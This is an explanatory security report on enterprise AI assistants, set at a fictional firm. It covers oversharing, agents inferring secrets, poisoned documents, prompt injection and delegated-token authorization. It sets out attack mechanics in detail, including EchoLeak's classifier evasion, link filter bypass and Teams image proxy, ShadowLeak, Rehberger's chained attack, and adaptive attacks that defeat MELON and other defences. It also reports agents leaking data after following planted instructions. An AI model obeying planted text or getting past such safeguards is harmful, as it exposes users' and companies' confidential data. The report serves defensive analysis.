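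### Files that too many people can open

An agent can give a harmful answer even when its permission filter works perfectly. In a comic video from December 2026, an employee asks Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot consults a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around losing her job in February. The video is fiction, but John (2026) explains in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* why the risk is real. Copilot draws only on company data that the user already has permission to view, but many employees can view far more than anyone intended. Some sites are open to the whole company, some links work for anyone who has them, and nobody may have reviewed a group's membership for years.

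Security people call this oversharing. It predates AI, but it did less harm when finding a file took effort. Ines might have been able to open the layoff plan for three years, but she would have had to know it existed or search through hundreds of folders. The assistant searches them all whenever she asks a question, so she may come across the plan without looking for it. Michael Bargury of Zenity told John that his company had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. He gave no numbers, and Zenity profits from the concern because it sells controls for agents. Microsoft also calls oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot, even though the concern could hurt its sales.

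A filter based on the existing permissions cannot help, because the permissions themselves are wrong. Brennick has to find the folders that too many people can read and correct their access lists. Until then, it can exclude sensitive sites from the assistant, as Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery setting does for Copilot. This is a stopgap, because it also excludes the useful documents on those sites.

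### Conclusions from documents anyone may read

Even if the layoff plan is properly locked away, Ines can still read the warehouse's maintenance calendar with no bookings after March, a notice that the lease ends in April, and a vacancy list frozen only for the northern site. No single document reveals a closure, but together they make one likely. An assistant asked to summarize next year's plans for the site may combine them and tell her the site may close.

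A patient employee could also piece together sensitive facts from scattered records, and companies have always accepted some of that risk. An agent does it quickly and may do it without being asked. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks for an expense report. The agent finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card for a recruiter at a competitor, and a search about non-compete clauses. In the report to the user's manager, it then mentions that the user may be looking for another job.

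Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 such cases. Each contained a harmless request, six available tools and a sensitive conclusion that no single tool's result supported. Two to five of the results held both information the task needed and a fragment of the secret, so the agent couldn't avoid the fragments and still do the task. Six agents completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. Turning on the models' step-by-step reasoning helped little, and the four models tested that way still leaked in 81.4% of their final answers. Instructions to protect privacy raised a combined score for completion and secrecy by about 3.4 points out of 100, from an average near 20. Special training raised it by 16.2 points on a separate set of cases.

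The cases were synthetic and concerned a personal assistant, although one of the five categories was proprietary and confidential information. The researchers made sure that every case contained a secret to infer, so the 88.6% figure does not measure how often ordinary requests allow such an inference. It does suggest that when a request allows one, the agent will usually infer the secret and write it down.

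Access lists work poorly here because they apply to documents one at a time. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy, applies to the movement of information instead. As *Privacy Conductor* (2026) summarizes it, each movement has a subject, a sender, a recipient, a type of information and a principle under which it passes, and all five must fit the norms of the setting. The restaurant charge may properly go to the manager as an expense, but a guess about the user's job search may not, even though it comes partly from the same charge.

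*CI-Work* (2026) applied this idea to agents doing company work. Its cases typically mixed four entries that the task needed with four sensitive ones that the agent should have left out. Violation rates ranged from 15.80% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.87% for Grok-3, both now older models. Agents that passed on more necessary information also tended to leak more, and agents leaked more when writing to people higher in the company than to people lower down. Making an agent more useful may therefore make it leak more unless its developers work on usefulness and confidentiality together.

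An agent with web access can also leak company data through its search queries. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) tested agents that alternated between searching the web and reading a company's documents. Across six open models, the agents frequently revealed private company information to an observer who could read only their searches, even when no single search revealed much. Training the agents only to do better at the task increased the leakage.

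### Planted documents

An attacker may prefer to mislead Brennick's staff. For example, someone could edit a page in a shared folder to give false bank details for a haulage supplier. When a clerk asks the assistant which account to pay, it would reply with the false number. Every employee is allowed to read the page, so a permission filter lets it through. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes the same point about instructions hidden in low-sensitivity documents, the kind of attack behind the 2025 EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The edited page needs no hidden instructions, because the attack works if the model treats the false bank details as evidence.

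The most detailed recent measurements come from the public web. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models 44 questions that called for recommendations about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced up to three of the real search results with pages that promoted a product or service. Each model answered each question once with clean results and once under each of six attacks, for 308 cases per model. An attack succeeded if the final answer recommended the promoted product or service.

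Attack success rates ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Hidden instructions worked only 0.3% of the time on average. A page made to look like an institution's succeeded in 14.2% of cases, and three apparently independent pages that agreed succeeded in 24.8%. The most effective attack, at 37.2%, combined a false authority with a review that cited it and a forum post that cited both. Models seem to have become good at ignoring planted commands but are still easily misled by planted evidence.

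Chen and colleagues then varied the number of false pages shown to Gemini 3 Flash. The attack succeeded 39% of the time with one false source, 55% with two distinct sources and 77% with three. Repeating the same page or changing its position in the results made little difference. A defensive prompt that told the model to scrutinize and compare sources lowered the success rate for all three models tested with it, from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini. Caution can also make agents less useful. In a small separate test of software add-ons for agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer to any of ten questions, even when nobody had tampered with the results.

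These figures probably don't transfer directly to company files, which Chen and colleagues didn't test, although they expect document assistants to have the same weakness. The attack is harder to begin at Brennick because anyone can publish a web page, but planting a company file takes an account or some other way in, such as a supplier's attachment that the connector copies automatically. But the experiment assumed that the search would return the planted page, and this may be easier to arrange inside a company, where only two or three documents mention the haulage supplier. The closest evidence for an indexed collection is *PoisonedRAG*, by Zou and colleagues (2025), which Chen and colleagues cite for the finding that a few inserted passages can make a model give the attacker's chosen false answer.

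Agreement between sources inside a company is also weaker evidence than it looks. For example, a clerk might copy the false account number from the page into a meeting note, and someone else might save the assistant's answer in an FAQ. The connector indexes both, so the next person who asks gets an answer that cites three sources, all of which come from the same edit.

### One answer in place of a list

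An ordinary search page would have shown the clerk several results with their titles, dates and folders. He might have noticed that one page gave a different number from last year's contract, or that someone had edited that page the day before. The assistant's reply merges the results into a sentence and leaves out both the disagreement and the dates. Chen and colleagues describe the change as users relying on the agent's judgement instead of inspecting the results themselves.

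Asking a model to check its own answer is a weak safeguard. In tests on technology products, Chen and colleagues had each model rate the credibility of its own answers from 0 to 1, and had another model rate the same answers without knowing whether an attack had taken place. When an attack had succeeded, the models rated their own answers 0.609 on average, while the other model rated them 0.297.

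Citations restore some of the information the clerk lost. If an answer includes the page's link, owner and date of last change, he can open the original and compare it with the contract. When he follows the link, the folder checks his access again, and a refusal reveals a fault in the assistant's filter. The harness should add these details from its record of the search, because a model that writes its own citations can cite a real document for a claim the document doesn't support. It should add them only after the permission filter has run, because a title alone can reveal a secret, as the title of Brenda's restructuring file does.

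A citation shows where a claim came from, but the claim may still be false. The assistant will cite the planted page accurately, and a clerk in a hurry may not open it. Better ranking of the retrieved documents could help before the clerk reads anything. In *AuthorityBench* (2026), choosing which documents to pass on by the apparent authority of their source improved answers more than choosing by relevance or usefulness. But a model judged the authority in that test, and the forged institutions in Chen and colleagues' experiment show that a page can fake the signs of authority. Brennick can do better than a web search because it knows who is responsible for supplier payments. It could record one register, which only the finance team can edit, as the source for bank details, and have the harness use that register for any question about them.

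Even with good citations, some false answers will get through, and Brennick then needs to know who received them. *AGL-1* (2026), a framework for governing AI in companies, lists the minimum to record for each retrieval: the search, the identity of the user or agent, the permission decision and the reason for it, and the identifiers and versions of the sources. When finance discovers the altered page, Brennick can use these records to list everyone whose answer drew on the false version and stop the payments that haven't gone out.

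## Instructions planted in what the agent reads

The page with the false bank details misled Brennick's assistant by giving it wrong information. An attacker can also plant text that tells an agent what to do, and so operate the agent's tools from outside the company. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, such hidden instructions almost never worked, but each attack had only one try per question, whereas a real attacker can send another email if the first fails.

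### Why the comparison with SQL injection fails

Planted instructions closely resemble SQL injection, an older attack in which an attacker types a piece of a database command into a web form and a poorly written program includes it in its own command. Parameterized queries prevent this because the database engine determines what the command does before it reads what the customer typed.

David C illustrates the difference with a recruitment example. A developer instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model has no earlier step that fixes its task, so the candidate's line can affect the result just as the developer's instruction does.

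Blocking known attack phrases doesn't work well either, because people can phrase an order in any number of ways, whereas a database command has a fixed grammar that software can recognize. David C advises companies to be wary of lists of blocked phrases, and of any product whose seller claims it can stop prompt injection altogether.

Ordinary business documents also contain instructions that the user wants the agent to follow. A supplier may ask on an invoice for a reference number to be included with the payment, and a clerk who tells the agent to pay the invoice expects it to include the number. An agent that ignored every instruction in its data would be safe from injection but not very useful. A useful agent has to work out which instructions serve the user's request, and it does so by reading text that an attacker may have written.

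According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and became rare only after years of data leaks, when software adopted better defaults. He fears a similar wave of attacks as companies add language models to most of their software, this time with no fix for the underlying cause.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending its user an email. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes each stage of the attack. The attacker needs no account at the target company, and the victim only has to keep using Copilot as usual.

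Copilot first had to retrieve the email. It searches the user's mailbox and company files, and an email on one subject would come up only for related questions. The researchers therefore wrote a long email covering many common workplace topics, so that some passage would match whatever the user asked.

Microsoft used a classifier, a model trained to recognize injected instructions, to screen input to Copilot's language model. The researchers got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. Colleagues often ask each other to gather information, so little distinguished the instructions from ordinary requests.

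The email told the model to find the most sensitive information in its input and put it in the address of a web link. A website's operator can log every address that browsers request from the site, so opening the link would send the information to the attacker. To prevent this, Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but its filter recognized only the usual way of writing a link, and the researchers used a rarer one. At this stage, the attack still required the victim to click the link.

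Browsers fetch images without a click, so the researchers had the model write an image in place of the link. The browser could load images for Copilot's page only from sites listed in the page's content security policy. The attacker's server was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and that service would fetch another address on request. The browser requested the image from Teams, and Teams passed the request, with the data in it, to the attacker's server. The email also told its "recipient" never to mention it, which kept Copilot from citing it as a source. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the victim would have seen something like a broken image.

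Only the first defence, the classifier, had to recognize an instruction. The link filter and the list of image sites were conventional web security measures that had gaps. Closing the gap in the link filter would have broken this chain, and closing the Teams route would have made the attack require a click again. A permission filter on the search would have made no difference, since the victim could open every document Copilot used. Ravia calls the underlying fault a "scope violation", in which text from an untrusted outsider directs the model to trusted internal data. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, and the email corresponds to the Tymshare customer.

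Microsoft began repairs in the spring and finished with a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It published its advisory on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip embedded images and the rarer kind of link from incoming external content, and report that Microsoft also added options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives Microsoft's severity rating as 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database's as 7.5.

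EchoLeak therefore shows only that the theft was possible on a live product. Ravia, whose employer sells protection against such attacks, also claims that no setting available to administrators could have prevented it. The same pattern appeared within months in ShadowLeak, where a crafted email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, connected to a Gmail account, find sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker's web address. The request left from OpenAI's servers, so a company watching its own network and computers might have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025.

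### How AgentDojo scores an agent

Researchers use benchmarks to measure how often attacks succeed, since a single successful attack does not give a rate. Debenedetti and colleagues released one of the most widely used, *AgentDojo* (2024), with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), which counts more than 900 combinations, explains that the benchmark simulates four settings: an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the chat service Slack. The agent has tools that read and change things in each.

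Each security test pairs a user's task with an attacker's. The user might ask the agent to summarize unread emails and forward the summary to the team lead, while the attacker wants the user's calendar sent to an outside server. The benchmark puts the attacker's instructions where outside text would normally appear, such as the body of one of the emails. After the agent finishes, ordinary code can check the simulated environment to see whether a particular email was sent or money moved, so no model has to judge the conversation. The benchmark also gives the agent the attacker's task as a direct request, to distinguish agents that resisted the attack from agents that could not have done the task anyway.

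Researchers report the share of attacks that reached their goal together with the share of user tasks that the agent completed. With the second number, readers can tell when an agent resists attacks by abandoning its tasks. An agent that stops whenever an email looks odd will never send the calendar away, but it will never give the team lead the summary either.

AgentDojo's original attacks were relatively simple, as its paper acknowledged, and developers become familiar with a fixed set of attacks over time. Its successor AgentDyn, described in *StepGuard* (2026), uses longer tasks and includes helpful instructions from third parties, such as a request on an invoice to include a reference number. A defence that blocks everything resembling an instruction will make the agent fail those tasks.

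### Success rates in 2026

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document describing the developer's tests of its new model. Anthropic used a benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. It built the benchmark with the security firm Gray Swan, the UK government's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, because Claude models were already close to the best possible score on the previous test. The benchmark measures the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

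| Model | Developer | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Anthropic ran this comparison itself and its models did best, so an outside check is useful. In late 2026, Gray Swan opened its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, whose items it keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. Google's models did best, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, and Anthropic's models were close behind (iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between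 AI Models*). Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did far worse, at 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*) and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A company that runs its assistant on an open model to keep its data in-house may be accepting a much higher risk of injection. Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself, though it also supplies testing tools to Anthropic.

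Other published figures are harder to compare. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol withstood 97.13% of indirect injections (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*), but a single score does not show what happens when an attacker tries again. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's system card for the earlier GPT-5.5 reported tests of known attacks on one kind of tool connection, and that Google had published no injection results for the Gemini 3 models.

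Where the agent works can matter as much as which model it runs on. Mythos 5 came second in the table above, yet 29.7% of attacks through a web browser succeeded against it when Anthropic turned off its additional safeguards. Only 0.93% of browser attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, which did worse in the table. The rate for Opus 5 was 3.70%, down from 31.5% for Opus 4.8. With Anthropic's auto mode, which adds filters on incoming text and a model that judges outgoing actions, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios.

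### What repeated attempts add up to

A rate of 1% sounds low until an attacker can try often. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, all *n* fail with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

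If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after 10 attempts, 50% after 69, and 87% after 200. An attacker can send 200 emails in a few seconds.

Measured results usually fall below this formula's predictions. The table's predictions use each model's measured rate for one attempt. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The figures for Opus 4.6, which was operating a computer through its screen, come from VentureBeat.

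| Model | One attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The main reason is that the one-attempt rate is an average over situations that differ. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time in half of a company's workflows and never in the other half. The average is 1%, but at least one of 200 attempts on a randomly chosen workflow succeeds only about 49% of the time, because in half the workflows no number of attempts is enough. Anthropic's test of Opus 5 operating a computer is an extreme example. Attackers made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and about 15 of the 2,800 succeeded, or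 0.54%. Successes spread at random would have reached about nine scenarios, but all of them fell in one, where the success rate was about 7.5%. Most of a company's workflows may therefore be safe, but the company probably can't tell in advance which ones aren't.

The formula's result can also be too low, because the formula assumes that the attacker learns nothing, while a real attacker who sees an attempt fail can change the wording. Sending one email to 200 Brennick employees is not really 200 separate tries. The same model processes every copy with the same instructions, so the attack will tend to work on many employees or on none.

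Detection works in the company's favour. Anthropic points out that its testers optimize against the test scenarios and get many attempts at each, whereas outside attackers usually don't know the target's setup and risk discovery with every attempt. That risk depends on what traces a failed attempt leaves. If the model reads a malicious email and ignores it, the only trace may be the email itself, sitting in a mailbox and looking odd.

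A result of zero also needs careful interpretation. If Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of the situations browser agents encounter, zero successful attacks would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with attacks working in up to about 2.3% of such situations. But the scenarios are not a random sample, and a determined attacker looks for situations the testers left out.

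### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. The published attack success rates for most of them were near zero. In the automated attacks, a program wrote a text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and used the score to write a better text. More than 500 people also attacked by hand in a competition. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

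Some defences change only the wording of the prompt. Spotlighting marks off the trusted or untrusted part of the input and tells the model how to treat it, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. When Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, the benchmark's own fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but the adaptive search raised them above 95%. One successful attack presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, so repeating the user's request did not contradict it. Microsoft uses spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, and Reddy and Gujral list marking external content first among their remedies for EchoLeak. Marking still makes casual attacks harder, but it is not a reliable defence against a persistent attacker.

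Training a model to ignore injected instructions did no better. MetaSecAlign, which was trained this way, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues think this happened because training on a fixed collection of attacks teaches a model to resist only those attacks. In earlier work on image recognition, training made a model robust only when developers generated new attacks against it as it learned.

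Of four filters that scan input for injections, including Microsoft's classifier, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Many of the injections that got through looked like office notes, such as a supposed company policy that rescheduling a meeting requires deleting a certain file. A filter strict enough to catch these would also block a lot of legitimate email. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having against unskilled attackers.

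A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, planted text probably caused them. In tests, a search for planted texts that get past MELON succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence works. With that information, the search found texts that told the agent not to make the malicious calls during the second run, and it succeeded 95% of the time.

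These attackers had advantages that a stranger sending an email would not have. They could query the defended system at length and, when attacking a filter, see its confidence score. The tests were meant to find out whether a defence can be broken at all. Several of the defences also protected models that are now old. The results are little help in estimating how often Brennick would lose data in a year, but they show that a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks is poor evidence that a defence is secure.

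Developers have since changed how they test. Anthropic cites the paper in its Opus 5 system card and now uses an attacking program that improves with practice. In the coding tests, however, the program had practised on earlier models, which makes for a weaker test than letting it adapt to Opus 5. It still found at least one successful attack in 13 of 40 coding scenarios, and in 4 of 40 with Anthropic's filter on incoming text. A public contest with rewards for breaking Opus 5 had not yet begun when Anthropic published the card.

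Training has improved too, though the best evidence comes from small models. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden. They ran two automated attack tools against one small model, collected the successful attacks, and retrained the model separately on each collection. New kinds of attack succeeded on as many as 19 of 40 difficult tasks when the model had been retrained on the larger collection of 7,132 attacks, but on at most 11 when it had been retrained on the smaller one of 4,282. The researchers suspect that the larger collection consisted mostly of rewordings of a few tricks. They then rewarded the attack tool for finding new techniques, and trained the model to check before each action whether it served the user's request. Ready-made attacks on AgentDojo then succeeded less than 0.5% of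 the time, and attackers who revised their texts over about 250 tries succeeded on at most 10% of the difficult tasks. The retrained model also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before (64.95% against 61.86%), so the added safety did not come from abandoning tasks.

Some attacks contain no instruction for a model to resist. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test auto mode in Claude Code, its programming agent, and the firm recorded an attack success rate of 0.00% across 72 scenarios with ten runs each. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) recounts how the researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of runs. Rehberger built a website, and the attack began with an ordinary request to summarize it. The site led the agent, through a refused request and a download, to a folder containing an unknown program.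 The agent refused to run the program but ran its own script in the same folder, where the attacker had left a booby-trapped file. Each step the agent took looked like normal problem-solving. No sentence on the site told it to do anything harmful, so a filter trained to find planted instructions would have found none.

### Whether the problem is unsolvable

In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (January 2026), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan call prompt injection an unsolvable problem that gets worse when models have tools and act on their own. They give the example of a drive-through worker, who would not hand over the cash drawer to a customer who ordered it along with a burger, because the worker considers who is asking and what is normal in that job, and stops to check when something feels wrong. A model receives all of this flattened into text, and its training pushes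 it to answer rather than hesitate.

The strongest counterargument is that the share of successful attempts fell by a factor of eight or more between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in Anthropic's browser, coding and computer-use tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also noted that OpenAI had admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. PYMNTS described a 1% success rate in Anthropic's tests as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem.

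Schneier reported the Opus 5 results in July, in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. He repeated that prevention is impossible in the general case but added that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases." These claims are compatible, since the attacks people have tried can succeed less often even if some working attack always exists. A commenter objected that nobody has proved the impossibility, and that a model with a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The January essay uses the word "unsolvable," but in it Schneier and Raghavan write that they don't know whether anyone can build a model that takes commands and untrusted text through one channel and is immune to injection. They also write that science can't yet say how much of the weakness comes from training.

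For a company deciding today, the general claim matters less than the damage one successful attack could do. If a planted email can only spoil a summary, a success rate of 2% in 15 attempts may be tolerable. If it can make Brennick's assistant send out the pay table, the same rate is far too high, since the attacker needs to succeed only once and can choose when to try. David C recommends deciding on that basis, and not using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable. He also passes on a rule from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, while a supplier's email is in its input, the assistant could do only what Brennick would let the supplier do.

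## Whose permissions the agent uses

Brennick's assistant cannot currently follow that rule. Its service account has the same rights regardless of who is asking or what text is in the model's input, so Brennick cannot reduce them when a supplier's email arrives. To limit the assistant's access by person or task, the company first has to decide whose permissions the assistant uses.

The assistant can keep its shared service account, log in as the employee who is asking, or use a delegated token, a credential that lets it act for a named user within stated limits.

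| | Shared service account | The user's own login | Delegated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines asks for Tomas's pay | The HR system returns it | The HR system refuses | The HR system refuses |
| Planted text takes over the assistant while it works for Tomas | The attacker can use every HR record, password reset and shared folder | The attacker can use everything Tomas can | The attacker can use what the token covers |
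| A thief copies the credential | Access to everything the account reaches, until someone replaces the key | Tomas's access, until someone ends his session | Access to one system, often for minutes |
| What the log shows | The service account | Tomas, as though he had done the work himself | Tomas and the assistant |

Harnesses often use a fixed key to access a service account. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) call such keys an antipattern in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft by engineers from Okta, Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and other companies. A key works for anyone who has it, so it doesn't identify who is using it, and companies tend to keep the same key for a long time because replacing it is awkward.

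A separate account suits some work. For example, the connector that copies Brennick's shared folders every night doesn't act for any particular user. Kasselman and colleagues allow such a program to obtain access in its own name if it proves its identity with something better than a stored secret. Problems arise when a program uses such an account to answer people with different access rights.

An easy option is to log the agent in as the user. Dominik Angerer, chief executive of the software company Storyblok, told IT Brew, in *AI agent data access has risk potential*, that most people he knows do this, and "suddenly the agent has the same rights as the user". That is one executive's impression. The arrangement does solve the problem of Ines and Tomas's pay, because the HR system now checks Ines's permissions. It does not prevent attacks that use planted text, such as EchoLeak, which stole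 only data that the victim was allowed to open. The damage also depends on whose login the agent has, and an agent logged in as an administrator can change other people's access.

The log gets worse in one respect, because it now names a user who may not have done the work. WorkOS points out in *OAuth's On-Behalf-Of flow for AI agents* (2026) that the user's name appears whether the work was done by the user, a script, an agent or somebody with a stolen session. In *The Agent Identity Problem*, Ismael Valenzuela of the SANS Institute describes an agent that summarizes a vendor's contract and follows instructions hidden in it. The agent collects every password and token in its input and posts them to an outside address. The user receives a normal summary, and the security team gets no alert.

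That attack needs credentials in the model's input, which would include any password Tomas types into the chat. Kasselman and colleagues therefore forbid giving the model any credentials. The harness can hold the credentials and attach them to a call after the model has written it.

Replacing passwords with tokens does not by itself make the log show whether the user or the agent acted. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a standard way to trade one token for another, for both impersonation and delegation. With impersonation, according to Token Protocol Explorer's *Token exchange impersonation*, the new token has no field for the acting party, so a system cannot distinguish it from one the user obtained personally. With delegation, the token identifies both the user and the acting party. Kasselman and colleagues identify the agent in a field called *client_id*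 and the user in one called *sub*, and they require the system that receives the token to use both fields when deciding whether to allow a request.

Their draft also requires each audit record to carry an identifier that links it to the other events of the same request. An investigator could then see that the assistant opened a pay record while summarizing an invoice. The names alone would look normal, since Tomas opens pay records every day.

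Naming the agent in a delegated token doesn't limit what the agent can do, either. A token that covered everything Tomas is allowed to do would be as useful to an attacker as his login.

### The overlap rule

An agent working for someone should be able to do only what that person may do, what the agent itself may do, and what the task requires. If *U* is the set of actions open to the user, *A* the set open to the agent and *T* the set within the task's scope, the permitted actions are those in all three:

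$$P = U \cap A \cap T$$

Suppose Tomas, a payroll clerk, asks the assistant to summarize invoice 2208 from the agency that supplies Brennick's temporary staff. He has permission to read and approve the agency's invoices, read pay records and send email. The assistant has four tools, which search documents, read HR records, reset passwords and send email.

| Action | Tomas may | The assistant may | The task includes it | Result |
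|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoice 2208 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read the agency's other invoices | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Read pay records | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Email an outside address | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Reset a colleague's password | No | Yes | No | Refused |
| Approve invoice 2208 for payment | Yes | No | No | Refused |

Without the task column, the first four actions would all be allowed. Someone at the agency could then hide a line in the invoice telling the assistant to collect the pay table and email it out, and both Tomas and the assistant would have permission for every step. With the task column, the hidden line can spoil the summary, but the assistant cannot get the pay table. The model's input still includes anything confidential from earlier in the chat, so Brennick should start such a task with a clean input.

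The rule works only if Brennick fixes the task's scope before the model reads the invoice. If the model could widen the scope afterwards, the hidden line could cause it to do so. Kasselman and colleagues likewise expect a planning step that turns a task described in ordinary language into a list of permissions before the agent requests access, but they don't explain how to do this. A programmer can write the list once for a "summarize this invoice" button, but when Tomas types a request such as "sort out the agency's bill", someone or something has to interpret what he meant, and any error carries over into every later check.

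### Exchanging a token, step by step

Companies usually put the rule into practice with OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a program act for people without learning their passwords. An authorization server checks each request for access and issues the tokens. Combining the steps that Kasselman and colleagues and OpenAI describe, Tomas's request would go like this:

1. Tomas signs in. His browser takes him to the authorization server, where he identifies himself, ideally with a passkey, which a fake login page cannot capture. He approves the assistant's access, and the assistant never sees how he logged in.
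2. He asks for the summary, and Brennick's system creates a task token. It ties the request to Tomas and to the running copy of the assistant, and it can state the purpose and scope.
3. The harness sends the task token to the authorization server, proves its own identity, and asks for access to the invoice system. The server compares the request with Tomas's rights, the assistant's rights and the task.
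4. If all three allow it, the server issues a short-lived credential that works only at the invoice system.
5. The harness presents this credential with its request for invoice 2208. The invoice system checks that the credential is genuine, current and meant for it, then applies its own rules to Tomas and the assistant.
6. The harness gives the text of the invoice to the model and keeps the credential to itself. When the task ends, the authority expires.

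The third step is the main advantage over using a service account. If planted text makes the model request pay records, the harness has no credential for the HR system, and the authorization server has grounds to refuse to issue one. OpenAI recommends the exchange partly because it lets a company decide whether to allow access before any credential is issued.

The credential may still allow more than the overlap. Its scope is typically a short label such as "read invoices", which would also give access to the agency's other invoices. OAuth has an extension for more detailed requests, which could name invoice 2208. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), a draft on access between separately run systems, allows for this extension. If the credential doesn't name the invoice, the invoice system itself has to check the invoice number against the task.

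### What the protocol and the drafts specify

Many agents reach their tools through a shared interface, the Model Context Protocol. The current edition of its *Authorization* (2026), dated 28 July 2026, makes authorization optional. If a provider of web-based tools supports it, the agent's software must name the tool server it wants a token for, and that server must reject tokens issued for any other. A server that needs data from another system must use a separate token rather than pass on the one it received, according to the protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), which also advises short token lifetimes. Binding a token to one server works only if the authorization server supports it.

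Tools that run on an employee's own computer take their credentials from the environment they run in. On a programmer's laptop, those may well be the programmer's own keys.

The protocol also specifies that when a token doesn't cover an action, the server should refuse and name the missing permission. Software acting for a user should then request a new token with the old permissions plus the missing one. This spares people from approving the same thing twice, but permissions accumulate. If Tomas's assistant gets permission to read his mail and later needs to send a message, its new token for the mail server covers both, even when it has finished reading. OpenAI's guide recommends grants that expire over a lasting expansion of access, which fits the overlap rule better.

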